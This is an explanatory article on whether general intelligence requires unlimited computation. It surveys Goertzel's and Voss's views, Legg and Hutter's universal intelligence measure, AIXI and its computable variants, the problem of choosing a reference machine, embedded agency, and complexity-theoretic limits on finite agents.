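# General Intelligence with Finite Computation, and the Trade-off Among Complex Goals

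## What the claim says and where it comes from

In artificial intelligence research, general intelligence means the ability to achieve many different goals in many different settings. Some theorists hold that a fully general intelligence, one that could pursue any goal equally well, would need unlimited computation. Real machines and brains have limited time, memory, energy and data. If the theorists are right, every real system does worse at some goals to do better at others, and generality is a matter of degree.

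### Origins

The idea took its present form in the early 2000s among a small group of researchers who wanted to return AI to its original ambition. Most of the field was then building programs for single tasks such as chess or medical diagnosis, which the group called narrow AI. Around 2002, Ben Goertzel and Cassio Pennachin were editing a book on the alternative, with the working title "Real AI". In *Who coined the term “AGI”?*, Goertzel recalls that he thought this title was too controversial and asked friends for a better one. Shane Legg, a former employee who later co-founded DeepMind, suggested "artificial general intelligence", or AGI. Goertzel learned afterwards that the physicist Mark Gubrud had already used the phrase in 1997. Springer published Goertzel and Pennachin's *Artificial General Intelligence* in 2006. Goertzel was never quite happy with the word "general", because he expected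 every real system to be better at some kinds of problems than at others.

Voss (2002), one of the book's contributors, had already argued in *Essentials of general intelligence* that highly adaptable systems can potentially learn to achieve any goal, but at a "hefty efficiency price". His example was Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov. Voss argued that if its designers had also wanted it to learn language, direct air traffic and diagnose illness, it would not have become champion, all other things being equal. The argument depends mostly on that last condition. With the same hardware and engineering effort, the point is hard to dispute, though it rests on a thought experiment without measurements. Voss did not think the loss of efficiency ruled out generality. Later in the same chapter, he held that only processing and storage capacity would limit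 the special skills a well-designed AGI could acquire.

Much of this discussion relies on Goertzel's definition of intelligence as "the ability to achieve complex goals in complex environments", which he and Pennachin give in the opening chapter of *Contemporary Approaches to Artificial General Intelligence*. They adapted the phrase from a robotics treatise by Winkless and Browning, who had written of behaving appropriately under unpredictable conditions. They conceded that the definition is subjective, since somebody has to judge which goals and environments count as complex. By this standard they found human intelligence "not all that general". Most people estimate probabilities badly in the abstract but much better when the same problem comes up in a familiar social situation. Outside the areas for which evolution equipped them, people fall back on slow and cumbersome tools such as mathematics.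 Pennachin and Goertzel guessed that any AGI with similarly limited resources would also have a mixture of general and special abilities.

In a talk early the next year, Goertzel (2007) placed AGI between two extremes, narrow AI and "totally general intelligence", which mathematicians had described in theory but which would need more computing power than the physical universe holds. His position has changed little since. In *Generative AI vs. AGI*, Goertzel (2023) writes that AI researchers broadly agree that arbitrarily general intelligence is probably impossible under realistic resource limits, and that any real system will be unacceptably slow at some learning tasks. Broad agreement isn't proof, and the claim of impossibility could still be proved or disproved.

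An exchange on an AGI mailing list in April 2008 revealed an ambiguity in the claim. Goertzel wrote that truly general AI is possible only with infinite processing power, which is likely not physically realizable. He added that it was still unknown how much generality a given amount of processing power allows, because the mathematics had not advanced far enough. A correspondent replied that the first point was trivial. The correspondent's own point was that any useful intelligence must have strong assumptions about the world built into it.

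The correspondent's reasoning starts from the fact that every learner must work out which of its past actions, in which situation, led to the present outcome. A truly general learner cannot dismiss any detail in advance. In a kitchen, it would have to track the sink, the three cupboards and the fly on the right-hand window, along with everything it saw in the moments before. The number of possible situations grows exponentially with the number of details. Even a camera with only 100 black-or-white pixels can produce 2^100 different images, or about 10^30, and a sequence of ten such images can take 2^1000 forms. No learner can try an action in each of them. To keep the computation manageable, designers have to decide beforehand which details matter. The correspondent thought that these decisions limit a system more than any shortage of time or memory, because once designers have made them,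 extra resources no longer guarantee that the system can learn everything.

Goertzel's limit loosens as hardware improves, but the correspondent's is in the program and remains on any machine. The exponential count is correct for a learner that treats every situation as unrelated to the others. It seems less clear that the assumptions needed to avoid it must be narrow. The assumption that neighbouring pixels usually belong to the same object, for example, helps with almost any photograph. Much of the later disagreement is about how much a finite system can achieve with such broad assumptions.

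### Agents, environments and budgets

A robot vacuum cleaner can illustrate the terms. The program that steers it is the *agent*. The agent receives observations from a camera and a bumper, and it chooses actions such as driving forward or turning. The *environment* is whatever responds to those actions, such as a flat with chair legs, carpets and a cat. After each action the agent also receives a number, the *reward*, which might be the amount of dust it has just picked up. The agent's *goal* is to collect as much reward as it can over time. The *budget* is all the finite resources the agent may use, such as battery charge, a cheap processor, a little memory for a map and a few weeks of trial runs.

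Suppose the manufacturer now wants the same robot to watch for burglars at night, with the same battery and processor. Patrols use some of the charge, and recognising faces uses some of the memory that held the floor map. The robot that does both jobs is a generalist, the one that only cleans is a specialist, and Voss's argument implies that the specialist will leave a cleaner floor.

Legg and Marcus Hutter, a theorist of ideal learning agents, chose this framework for a formal definition of intelligence. They delivered goals through a reward signal to avoid assuming that an agent understands language. They pointed out that people can't explain a task to a dog either, so trainers use treats. Using a reward signal makes the goal part of the environment. The flat that gives reward for dust and the flat that gives reward for spotting burglars count as two environments, even if they have the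 same furniture, so a list of all environments is also a list of all goals. Goertzel preferred to keep goals and environments separate in his own formal measures, which *The General Theory of General Intelligence* (2021) describes.

### A measure of generality

In *Universal Intelligence*, Legg and Hutter (2007) set out to turn the informal idea of an "ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments" into a single number. They used the widest range they thought reasonable, which is every environment whose behaviour a computer program could describe, including random behaviour with computable probabilities. Because there are infinitely many of these environments, an average over them has to give some more weight than others.

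Legg and Hutter give more weight to simple environments. They justify this with Occam's razor, the principle that one should prefer the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. For example, someone who sees the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8 expects 10. The formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 also produces those four numbers for k = 1 to 4, but its next value is 58, which most people would not consider the intelligent guess.

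The measure of simplicity is *Kolmogorov complexity*, written K, the length in bits of the shortest program that produces a given object. A string of a trillion zeros has low complexity because a short program can print it. A long string of coin tosses almost always has high complexity because there are too few short programs to produce most long strings. There are 2^n strings of n bits but fewer than 2^(n−10) programs shorter than n − 10 bits, so fewer than one string in a thousand can be produced by a program more than ten bits shorter than the string.

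Program length depends on the programming language. K therefore always refers to some *reference machine*, the universal computer that runs the programs. If one switches to another machine, a fixed interpreter program can translate, and K rises by at most the length of that interpreter, whatever the object. With K in hand, the universal intelligence measure is:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) · V(π, μ)

- π is the agent. Formally it is any rule that takes the history of observations, rewards and actions so far and gives probabilities for the next action.
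- μ is one environment, with its goal included, and Σ adds up the results over all computable environments.
- V(π, μ) is the total reward that the agent can expect to collect in that environment. Legg and Hutter admit only environments whose total reward never exceeds 1, so V lies between 0 and 1.
- 2^(−K(μ)) is the weight of the environment. Each additional bit of complexity halves it.

Weights fall quickly as complexity rises. An environment with a complexity of 10 bits has a weight of 1/1,024, and one with 20 bits has a weight of about one in a million, so a perfect score in the second adds only as much to Υ as a score of 0.1% in the first. Deep Blue does badly because it is good only at chess, which is a single, fairly complex environment and so has little weight. Legg and Hutter compare it with a crude learner that keeps a table of what it saw, what it did and what reward followed. Nine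 times out of ten the learner picks the action with the best record, and otherwise it picks one at random. It is very bad at chess but still gets the higher Υ, because it exploits simple regularities in a vast number of environments where Deep Blue does nothing useful.

They reached that ranking by argument, without computing either score, since no program can compute K for every object. The choice of reference machine is another weakness. Even a 100-bit interpreter, which is short next to a long program, can change an environment's weight by a factor of up to 2^100. Legg and Hutter expected the difference to be small for reasonable machines. In *Distribution of Environments in Formal Measures of Intelligence*, Hibbard (2008) showed that the measure is biased unless the allowed machines are restricted. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), including Legg and Hutter, accept in the Google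 DeepMind report *From AGI to ASI* that the choice may matter in practice. Even a careful measure of generality therefore depends on a prior judgement about which environments count.

Υ also has no term for the computational budget. Two agents with the same behaviour get the same score, even if one runs on a phone and the other would need a computer the size of a galaxy. *Universal Intelligence* places no limits on an agent's internal workings, which is useful for defining an ideal but hides the trade-off between goals. *The Relativity of AGI* (2026) argues that "this system is general" is not a stable claim until one states the resources and the mix of tasks, because the score changes with both.

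### Four meanings of "unsolvable"

People who say that no agent can solve every problem may be referring to any of four limits, and unlimited computation would remove only one of them.

Some problems are *uncomputable*, meaning that no program solves them, however long it runs. The standard example is the halting problem, which asks for a program that can tell whether any given program will eventually stop. Computing K is another. For any single program, the right answer is either "stops" or "runs forever", so a trivial specialist that always prints the right one is never wrong about that program. An agent is certain to fail only if it has to handle every program.

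*Intractable* problems can be solved in principle, but solving them takes more computation than anyone has. A program that followed every possible line of a chess game to its end would play perfectly, but no physical computer could finish running it. The correspondent's kitchen is another example, since unlimited computation would remove the difficulty. Genewein and colleagues caution that such limits often describe the worst case, and that approximate methods frequently do well with a small fraction of the computation the worst case requires.

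No single agent scores highest in every environment. Legg and Hutter describe a game in which a questioner lays twenty $10 notes on a table and asks "Yes or No?" about each. Answering "Yes" wins the note, so by the thirteenth note any intelligent player says "Yes", but the questioner shoots anyone who says "Yes" to that note. A less intelligent player who hadn't noticed the pattern might survive. More computation would not have helped the intelligent player, who lacked information and had no way to get it in time. One can construct a trap like this for any agent. Legg and Hutter accepted this consequence in an earlier paper, *A Formal Measure of Machine Intelligence* (2006), writing that an intelligent agent "may not be the best possible in any specific environment". Even AIXI, Hutter's ideal agent, which has the highest possible Υ, is not the top scorer everywhere. Hibbard's paper contains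 a related result for a finite version of the measure. It is one of the no-free-lunch theorems, in which all methods tie when every possible problem counts equally.

Finally, some goals allow *no perfect score*. In another of Legg and Hutter's games, a player guesses how many heads will come up when two 50-cent coins are tossed, and keeps both coins if the guess is right. With fair coins, the best strategy is always to guess one head, which is right half the time and earns an average of 50 cents a round. Even an agent that only plays this game can't earn more on average, so an imperfect score is not evidence of a trade-off among goals.

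### What "equally well" has to mean

The coin game also shows why raw scores are a poor test of generality. With fair coins, the most a player can average is fifty cents a round. If both coins always landed heads, the same average would be poor, because a player who noticed could earn a dollar every round.

Taken literally, "equally good at every goal" is very easy to achieve. If every goal on a list takes some effort to earn reward, an agent that does nothing scores zero on all of them and needs no computation. Not all goals take effort, though. Legg and Hutter describe a very complex environment that gives the maximum reward whatever the agent does, so doing nothing is optimal there. A complex environment therefore need not be difficult, which is also a problem for definitions that mention only complex goals and environments. A capable agent could also make itself equally good at every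 goal by deliberately performing worse at its strengths, but nobody who wants general intelligence wants equality of this kind.

A better benchmark for each goal is the best specialist's performance, meaning the highest expected reward that any agent could achieve within a fixed budget. The claim worth testing is then that no finite agent matches the best specialist at every goal.

In this form the claim is true, but partly for a reason unrelated to finite computation. If two flats look identical from the doormat, but a robot is rewarded only for turning left first in one and right first in the other, then each flat has a perfect specialist and no robot can match both, even with unlimited computation. Limited computation creates a further gap only in cases like the vacuum cleaner that also guards the house, where a sufficiently powerful machine could match both specialists but one with realistic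 computing resources cannot. Goertzel said in 2008 that the mathematics could not yet settle how large this second kind of gap is for the goals people actually have, or how quickly it closes as computing resources grow.

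## The view that unlimited computation solves the problem and only efficiency remains

Marcus Hutter, Shane Legg and Jürgen Schmidhuber, who worked together at the Swiss AI institute IDSIA in the 2000s, hold that real machines fall short of full generality only because their computation is limited. Hutter wrote a formula for an agent that can pursue any goal in any computable environment, and he argued that no unbiased agent could be more intelligent. If he was right, researchers already knew what to build and only had to find a version that needs less computation.

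### The argument

Hutter (2003), in *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, begins by assuming unlimited computing resources. Some AI problems, such as playing perfect chess, then become trivial. Driving a car stays hard because nobody has stated the problem precisely enough for a computer to start on it. Hutter concludes that AI lacks a definition as well as speed, and he proposes his ideal agent, AIXI, as that definition. He writes that only "(mere) computational questions" remain after that. In the slides for a talk, *Unifying Foundations of Intelligent Agents* (2016), he again credits AIXI with turning a conceptual problem into a purely computational one.

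By many definitions, an intelligent system maximizes some quantity while interacting with a changing environment. Pennachin and Goertzel argued that the choice of quantity hardly matters for most purposes, because Hutter's construction gives a program that maximizes it if memory and speed are unlimited. They drew the broader conclusion that anyone who accepts such a definition should see the creation of AGI as "basically a problem of dealing with the issues of space and time efficiency".

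They sketched a simple machine of this kind with a data store, a main program and a meta-program. The meta-program records the system's complete internal state and everything it has sensed. It then searches all programs below a certain length for the one with the highest expected score and installs it as the main program. A designer who wants a different goal changes only the score. On this view, one design serves every goal, and limited computation is the only reason to specialize.

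Pennachin and Goertzel noted that the thesis assumes ordinary computers can in principle do whatever a mind does. Nearly all computer scientists believe this, but a few people, such as the physicist Roger Penrose, deny it. The thesis also applies only to machines with massive resources, which most AGI theorists considered remote from practical work. For the practical case, Pennachin and Goertzel coined the term "efficient intelligence", the ability to achieve intelligence with severely limited resources. A program that scores 500 on an imaginary computer IQ test using 5,000 machines is more intelligent than one that scores 100 using a single machine, but has less efficient intelligence.

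Later work mostly supports the claim that the choice of quantity hardly matters. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) replaces AIXI's reward with a score for the agent's entire history. An optimal agent still exists if the score is continuous, which roughly means that a long enough initial part of the history determines the score to any desired accuracy. A score for collecting dust meets this condition if later dust counts for less and less. The goal of never letting the battery run flat fails it, because one flat battery after a million faultless years changes the score from one to zero. The thesis therefore covers a very wide range of goals, though the proof doesn't extend to all of them.

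### AIXI's decision rule

AIXI combines two older ideas. In the 1960s Ray Solomonoff worked out a method of prediction that considers every program that could have produced the data so far and gives more weight to the shorter ones. Decision theory supplies the rule of choosing the action with the highest expected reward. At each step, AIXI's next action is:

argmaxₐ max_p Σ_q 2^(−ℓ(q)) · V(p, q)

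- q is any program that reproduces all the observations and rewards so far when it receives the agent's past actions as input. Each q is a hypothesis about the environment, with the goal included.
- ℓ(q) is the length of that program in bits, which sets its weight in the same way as K does in the universal intelligence measure.
- p is a complete plan for responding to whatever happens next. It must agree with what the agent has already done and take action a now.
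- V(p, q) is the total reward that plan p would collect in environment q from now until the end of the period that the agent cares about.
- argmaxₐ picks the action a whose best plan has the highest weighted total.

Suppose the robot vacuum cleaner can clean a room on the left or a room on the right, and it has gone left twice and found one unit of dust each time. Suppose also that only three programs exist. In an 8-bit program, the left room is always clean, which contradicts the history, so AIXI drops that program. In a 10-bit program, the left room always has one unit of dust and the right room has none. In a 12-bit program, the left room has one unit and the right room has three. The last two programs fit the history, and their weights are 1/1,024 and 1/4,096, a ratio of four to one, so their probabilities are 80% and 20%.

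With one step left, going left earns 1 unit and going right earns an average of 0.2 × 3 = 0.6, so AIXI goes left. With ten steps left, going left every time earns 10 units. Trying the right room once and then staying with the better room earns 9 units if the 10-bit program is correct and 30 if the 12-bit program is, for an average of 0.8 × 9 + 0.2 × 30 = 13.2. AIXI therefore goes right, without needing a separate rule for exploring. If it finds no dust there, the 12-bit program is ruled out and the robot goes back to the left room.

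The real AIXI does this with infinitely many programs. It maximizes the same weighted sum that defines the universal intelligence measure, so no agent scores higher on that measure. Genewein and colleagues note that Solomonoff's method also makes the fewest prediction errors on average across all computable environments.

AIXI uses experience efficiently. Hutter's example is a message encrypted with RSA, a common cipher whose public key is the product of two large prime numbers. The decryption procedure is short to describe, so AIXI needs very little experience to learn it. Running the procedure requires finding the two primes, which would take an ordinary computer far too long. Hutter considered this separation of data efficiency from computing time one of the key insights of his theory, because it let him define the ideal agent first and deal with computing time later.

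### AIXItl and the cost of trying every program

To get something that a computer could run, Hutter designed AIXItl, which considers only programs of up to l bits that respond within t computation steps. Every program proposes an action and gives an estimate of the reward it will collect. An inflated estimate could win unfairly, so AIXItl admits a program only if there is a formal proof that its estimates never exceed its true expected reward. The algorithm works as follows:

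1. Write out every string of a chosen length, and keep those that are valid proofs that some program never overestimates.
2. Discard any program longer than l bits.
3. Run each remaining program on the history so far. If it doesn't answer within t steps, set its estimate to zero.
4. Take the action proposed by the program with the highest estimate.
5. Read the new observation and reward, and return to step 3.

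Suppose one program proposes going left with an estimate of 8 units, another proposes going right with an estimate of 11, and a third runs out of time. AIXItl goes right, even if going left would have earned 12, because the program that proposed going left could not justify an estimate above 8.

Hutter proved that AIXItl's estimates are at least as high as those of any program within the limits that has a short enough proof that it is honest. He also listed gaps in this guarantee. A program may act well but take too long to justify its actions, or the proof of its honesty may be too long or may not exist. A program may also have to continue a plan that another one started, which Hutter compares to taking over someone else's chess game.

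There are about 2^l programs, each of which may run for t steps, so AIXItl needs on the order of t·2^l steps for each action. Checking the proofs happens only once but takes far more steps than that, because the proofs are typically much longer than the programs they are about. AIXItl is a generalist that competes with every specialist within its limits by using about 2^l times as much computation as any one of them. With only as much computation as one specialist, it would have to reduce t by that factor. Even with the full amount, it isn't guaranteed to perform best in each environment, because its estimates are averages over all environments that fit the history.

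The factor 2^l soon becomes enormous. A 400-bit program is only as long as 50 characters of text, but there are 2^400 such programs, or about 2.6 × 10^120. The physicist Seth Lloyd estimated in 2002 that the observable universe can have performed about 10^120 elementary operations in its whole history. Running every program for just one step would take more than twice that many operations for a single decision. A supercomputer that performs 10^18 operations per second can do about 3 × 10^25 in a year. If each program may run for a million steps, that is enough to try all the 64-bit programs, which are eight characters long, before choosing one action. Doubling the hardware would allow programs only one bit longer to be tried in the same time.

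This calculation rules out AIXItl as a practical design, and Pennachin and Goertzel agreed that it is not a good way to build an AGI. The calculation doesn't rule out general intelligence on a finite machine, because AIXItl searches blindly, without using what promising programs have in common.

### Cheaper ways to search

*Levin search*, which Leonid Levin described in 1973, applies to problems whose answers are easy to check, such as factoring a number. It runs all programs in alternation and gives each one a share of the time that halves with every additional bit of length. If a program of k bits solves the problem in s steps, the search takes roughly 2^k · s steps. The exponent is the length of the program that works, whereas in AIXItl it is the maximum length allowed. Finding a 20-bit solution takes about a million times as long as running it directly, which is practical for quick programs,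 but finding a 400-bit solution is still infeasible.

Schmidhuber's *OOPS* (Optimal Ordered Problem Solver) also interleaves programs, but it stores its solutions to earlier tasks so that new programs can use them. If a solution takes 60 bits to write from scratch but only 15 bits as a change to a stored program, the slowdown factor falls from about 10^18 to about 33,000. Pennachin and Goertzel report that OOPS did very well on the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving a stack of discs between pegs, but they expected that scaling it up to human-level AGI would be a huge task. The savings also depend on how much a new task resembles the old ones, and the stored programs are of little use for an unrelated task.

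In 2003 Schmidhuber proposed the *Gödel machine*, a program that searches for proofs about its own code. It rewrites its code when it finds a proof that doing so would earn more reward than searching further. It can rewrite any part of itself, including its proof searcher. It could start by running AIXItl and switch to another method once it had proved that method was better. Kurt Gödel showed that any consistent formal system that includes arithmetic leaves some truths unproved, so the machine has to pass up improvements that it can't prove. No one has built a complete version.

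Hutter found another way to remove the factor 2^l, but only by adding a fixed amount of initial computation that he called "unfortunately even larger". In his doctoral thesis, *Machine Super Intelligence*, Legg (2008) asks whether the theory has solved AI and answers "Not quite". He writes that the practical methods derived from it so far were "a mere shadow of their original founding theory". A year later Joel Veness, Hutter and colleagues presented an approximation of AIXI that learned some simple games, including a version of Pac-Man in which the player can't see the whole maze. It did this by considering a much smaller class of environments.

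Hutter himself raised the possibility that no efficient algorithm follows from the theory. Evolution has performed an enormous amount of computation and may have stored the results in human genes as shortcuts that guide our reasoning. If so, designers could not derive an efficient algorithm from a simple definition of intelligence and would have to copy the shortcuts or rediscover them. Nearly all of the work could then remain even if the efficiency thesis is correct.

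### What a large budget doesn't buy

No computer can run AIXI, however powerful it is, so efficiency is not the only obstacle. *On the Computability of AIXI* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) proves this for every choice of reference machine. If some program computed AIXI's choices, another program could contain a copy of it and act as an environment. This environment would give no reward as long as the agent did what AIXI would do, and full reward forever once the agent did anything else. After enough steps without reward, AIXI's expected reward from carrying on would be almost nothing. But because the environment is a computable program, it has some positive weight in AIXI's sum, perhaps one in a million, and doing something else must be worth at least that much. AIXI would therefore choose an action that AIXI does not choose, which is a contradiction.

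Leike and Hutter then considered a weaker requirement. A function is *limit computable* if some program produces provisional answers that eventually settle on the correct one, even if nobody can tell when they have settled. Standard AIXI is not limit computable either, because it has to determine whether two actions have exactly the same value, which no such program can always do. A second obstacle is that, when the future is infinite, AIXI's usual definition counts only the rewards in futures that never end. Leike and Hutter fixed both problems by accepting any action whose value is within a small margin of the best and by counting all rewards. The resulting agent is limit computable, and the margin can shrink towards zero over time.

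This is a good reply to the charge that AIXI is useless because it is uncomputable, and it fits the view of Genewein and colleagues that universal intelligence is a score that more computation and data can raise in principle, given the right algorithms. But it doesn't establish how much computation is enough, so a finite amount gives a provisional answer of unknown quality. Leike and Hutter also showed that for some reference machines, no program can always find an action within one ninth of the best possible value.

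Unlimited computation also doesn't give an agent experience. In one of Hutter's examples, only one of a large number of actions brings a reward. With a lock that has 10,000 possible codes, for instance, any agent may have to fail 9,999 times, however fast it computes. Hutter also describes a robot that works perfectly until its battery is almost empty and then stops for good. It has too little time to learn about recharging, so its designers must build in some ability to survive, just as animals have reflexes and a protected childhood. In both cases an agent does better only if it starts with some knowledge of its environment. Before its first step, AIXI can hold such knowledge only in its prior, which depends on the reference machine.

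### The choice of reference machine

Pure prediction depends only slightly on the reference machine, because a different machine adds at most a fixed number of errors before the predictor learns from the data. In 2003 Hutter thought the same was true of AIXI. But AIXI also acts, so it can avoid the data that would correct its errors. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) showed that the choice of machine can therefore make AIXI perform very badly.

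Leike and Hutter's main example is the *dogmatic prior*. For any rule of behaviour that a program can follow, such as always turning left, they construct a reference machine that gives a great deal of weight to one particular environment. This environment behaves normally as long as the agent follows the rule, but after the first deviation it gives zero reward forever, a state they call hell. An agent that follows the rule never finds out whether hell exists, so the weight of this environment never falls. The prior can be set so that AIXI expects any deviation to yield less than 1% of the maximum reward. AIXI then follows the rule for as long as it expects more reward than that from doing so.

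Leike and Hutter apply this to a task in which the agent earns a reward for each bit it predicts correctly. A rule that gets only every third bit right earns a third of the maximum, while tossing a coin would earn about half. With the wrong reference machine, AIXI keeps to the worse rule. They also describe an *indifference prior* for an agent that cares only about a fixed number of steps. Every program on its reference machine begins with random bits that scramble the agent's actions. All scramblings have equal weight, so no action looks better than any other.

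One of the results that follow, "Some AIXIs are Stupid", shows that AIXI can score arbitrarily close to the minimum on the universal intelligence measure if we choose a suitable machine for it. If we instead choose the machine for the measure, we can make any computable behaviour, even doing nothing, score close to the maximum.

Hutter had also proved that AIXI is *Pareto optimal*, meaning that no other agent does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. Leike and Hutter proved that every agent has this property. For any agent and any rival, one can construct an environment that gives full reward for the agent's choice and none for the rival's at the first moment they choose differently. Every rival therefore does worse than the agent in some environment, so even an agent that does nothing is Pareto optimal. Leike and Hutter concluded that their results undermine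 all existing claims that AIXI is optimal, although it may still serve as a gold standard relative to a chosen machine. An agent with unlimited computation still faces trade-offs among goals, because somebody has to choose the machine, and that choice favours some environments over others.

Designers could try to avoid these contrived machines by choosing a natural one, but nobody has a satisfactory definition of a natural machine. Leike and Hutter agree that their examples are unnatural. The indifference machine has no programs shorter than the number of steps the agent cares about. Markus Müller (2010) looked for a definition by studying how easily universal machines simulate one another, and found that the method has no stable solution. Requiring that each machine can run the other's programs with a short interpreter doesn't reliably exclude contrived machines either. With the 1% threshold,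 the dogmatic machine can run every program of the ordinary machine after a seven-bit prefix. The ordinary machine needs a longer interpreter to run the dogmatic machine's programs, but how long depends on which ordinary machine one started from. In practice, a simple and familiar programming language would probably avoid the worst cases, though no theorem guarantees this.

Defenders can also add exploration. In 2013 Tor Lattimore defined BayesExp, an agent that sometimes acts only in order to learn. Its average performance approaches the best possible from the situations it reaches, whatever the reference machine. Leike's thesis contains a limit-computable agent based on it. But BayesExp has to take exploratory actions that, by its own estimate, are very likely to be extremely harmful or dangerous. It can also meet the performance criterion by falling into a trap, because even the best possible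 behaviour there yields very little reward. Leike and Hutter leave open what a better criterion would be.

### An agent inside its own world

Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian organisation that studies the risks of advanced AI, have a different objection, which is that AIXI is outside its environment and exchanges only actions and observations with it. *Embedded Agency* (2019), an essay from the institute, calls such agents "dualistic" and points out that they need to be larger than the world they reason about. A real robot is a small part of its world and is made of the same materials as the rest of it. Hutter has accepted this description of AIXI. *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) compares AIXI to a person playing a video game, who watches the screen and presses buttons but is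 never inside the game. None of AIXI's hypotheses allows for water reaching its circuits and changing how it makes decisions.

Soares and Fallenstein's *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, MIRI's technical research agenda, lists realistic models of the world and *logical uncertainty* among the problems to work on. Logical uncertainty is uncertainty about what follows from what one already knows, such as whether a particular thousand-digit number is prime. AIXI has no logical uncertainty because its formula takes the output of every program as given.

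A defender can answer that logical uncertainty is just a shortage of computation. This is correct for the prime number, but it seems less convincing when the world contains another agent of equal power. If each agent tries to predict the other by simulating it, neither simulation can finish before the other, and making both agents faster doesn't help. When two AIXIs meet, there is the additional problem that neither is among the other's hypotheses, because these are all computable programs, or programs whose probabilities a computer can approximate from below, and AIXI is neither.

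The simplest remedy is to let the agent predict its own actions and its observations together, as a single stream of data. Wyeth and Hutter analysed this version, which they call joint AIXI, and found that it can fail even in an environment that only repeats each action back to the agent. For some sequences of actions, it never reliably learns to predict the echo. This may not matter much in practice, because an adversary has to choose the actions and joint AIXI might never choose them itself. A small correction that makes the probabilities add up to one also lets it learn any deterministic environment.

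MIRI researchers found a better solution with *reflective oracles*. A reflective oracle is an imaginary device that answers questions about the output of programs, including programs that consult the oracle. When any definite answer would make itself false, the oracle answers at random. Agents that use the oracle can include one another, and themselves, among their hypotheses. Wyeth and Hutter regard the resulting agent, reflective AIXI, as an excellent approach that deserves more attention. Because a limit-computable reflective oracle exists, reflective AIXI has an algorithm that gives provisional answers and improves them over time. No one has shown this for the original AIXI without allowing a margin of error. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) also uses reflective oracles to define a universal agent that is part of the world it predicts.

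These constructions answer much of MIRI's objection for agents with unlimited computation. Wyeth and Hutter say a serious limitation of reflective AIXI is that it still places no bound on computation, so it isn't clear how such an agent would treat the chance to improve itself.

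## What has been proved about the limits of finite agents

Mathematicians have also studied agents with limited time, memory or program length. For their theorems to support the idea that finite resources force a trade-off among goals, a larger budget must close the gap between the generalist and the specialists. Theorems about time and memory meet this condition, but the no-free-lunch theorems, which people cite most often in this debate, don't, because they apply equally to agents with unlimited computation.

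### Time

Hartmanis and Stearns (1965), in *On the computational complexity of algorithms*, classified sequences of digits by the number of operations a machine needs to print the first n digits. They found that every computable sequence falls within some time limit, but no single limit covers them all. The modern version of their result, the *time hierarchy theorem*, concerns yes-or-no questions. Suppose f(n) and g(n) are limits on the number of steps a program may take to answer a question n characters long. If g(n) grows faster than f(n) · log f(n), programs can solve some problems within g(n) steps but not within f(n). For example, programs can solve some problems in n³ steps but not in n².

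The proof constructs such a problem with a *diagonal argument*, in which one program does the opposite of whatever each rival does:

1. A program is a string of characters, so it can be the input to another program.
2. A universal simulator can run any program from its code. In *Lecture 5*, notes for a University of Washington course, the simulator needs about C · T · log T steps to run a program that takes T steps by itself. C depends on the program but not on its input.
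3. Define a program D, which receives the code of some program P, n characters long. D runs P on P's own code and stops the simulation after n³ steps. If P has answered "no" by then, D answers "yes". Otherwise D answers "no".
4. Suppose that a faster program Q gives the same answers as D in only n² steps, and run both on Q's code. The simulator has time to finish, so D obtains Q's answer and gives the opposite one. Q therefore doesn't give the same answers as D.

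The last step works only if Q's code is long enough. With 1,000 characters, Q takes at most a million steps, and the simulator takes about 20 million times C steps. If C is 10, that makes 200 million steps, which is below the limit of a billion. If C is 100, the simulator needs 2 billion steps, which exceeds the limit. Arora and Barak (2006) avoid this problem in *Complexity Theory* by letting infinitely many strings represent each program, since any program can be lengthened with characters that do nothing. With 10,000 characters and C still at 100, the simulator needs about 270 billion steps, and the limit rises to a trillion.

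This becomes a result about goals if we treat the question about each program as a separate goal. As with the halting problem, each goal has a trivial specialist that always prints the right word. A generalist that takes at most n² steps gets infinitely many of these goals wrong. If it got only finitely many wrong, a programmer could add a list of corrections and have a fast program for the whole problem, which the theorem rules out. D gets every goal right in about n³ steps, so the gap between the generalist and the specialists comes entirely from the time limit.

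The theorem also has consequences for problems more familiar than what a program does with its own code. In 1981 Aviezri Fraenkel and David Lichtenstein used it to show that perfect play in chess, generalized to boards of any size, takes time that grows exponentially with the size of the board.

The theorem is too coarse to settle whether the robot vacuum cleaner must clean worse because it also guards the flat, since sharing a processor between two jobs only halves the time for each. Hartmanis and Stearns proved that multiplying a time limit by a constant doesn't let their machines compute any new sequences, because the machines can already do more in each step by using a larger set of symbols. Later proofs for models closer to ordinary computers show that even a small constant factor can make more problems solvable. All these results assume well-behaved limits such as n² or 2^n. Some other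 limits can be raised enormously without making any new problem solvable.

The theorem describes what happens as questions get longer, so it doesn't apply to chess on an ordinary board or to any other problem with a finite list of questions. A program can store every answer to a finite list in a table and look each one up quickly.

### Memory

Such a table takes up memory, and we can work out how much by counting possible agents. Let B be the number of bits in an agent's initial program and stored data. There are 2^B ways to set those bits, so there are at most 2^B different agents. Suppose that each of N goals requires one exact behaviour that takes m bits to write down, such as the right answers to m yes-or-no questions, and that the behaviours are unrelated, as if someone had chosen every answer by tossing a coin.

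The N goals then allow 2^(mN) combinations of correct behaviours. An agent responds to each goal in a fixed way, so it gets all N goals right under only one of these combinations. Every combination has a suitable agent only if 2^B is at least 2^(mN), so N can be at most B/m. For example, an agent with B = 1,000,000 can manage at most 1,000 goals with m = 1,000.

If there are more goals than that, a designer can still choose which ones the agent gets right, but this hardly helps. Suppose there are 10,000 goals. The chance that a particular agent gets a particular set of 1,005 of them right is 1 in 2^1,005,000. There are 2^1,000,000 agents and about 2^4,700 ways to pick 1,005 goals out of 10,000. Multiplying these numbers gives a chance of at most about 1 in 2^300 that any agent gets 1,005 goals right. So even the best million-bit agent almost certainly fails at about nine tenths of the goals.

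A specialist in any one of the 10,000 goals needs little more than 1,000 bits of memory, and an agent with slightly more than ten million bits could get all of the goals right. Limited memory alone can therefore cause a trade-off. A faster processor would not help, because the right answers were set by coin tosses, which an agent cannot compute.

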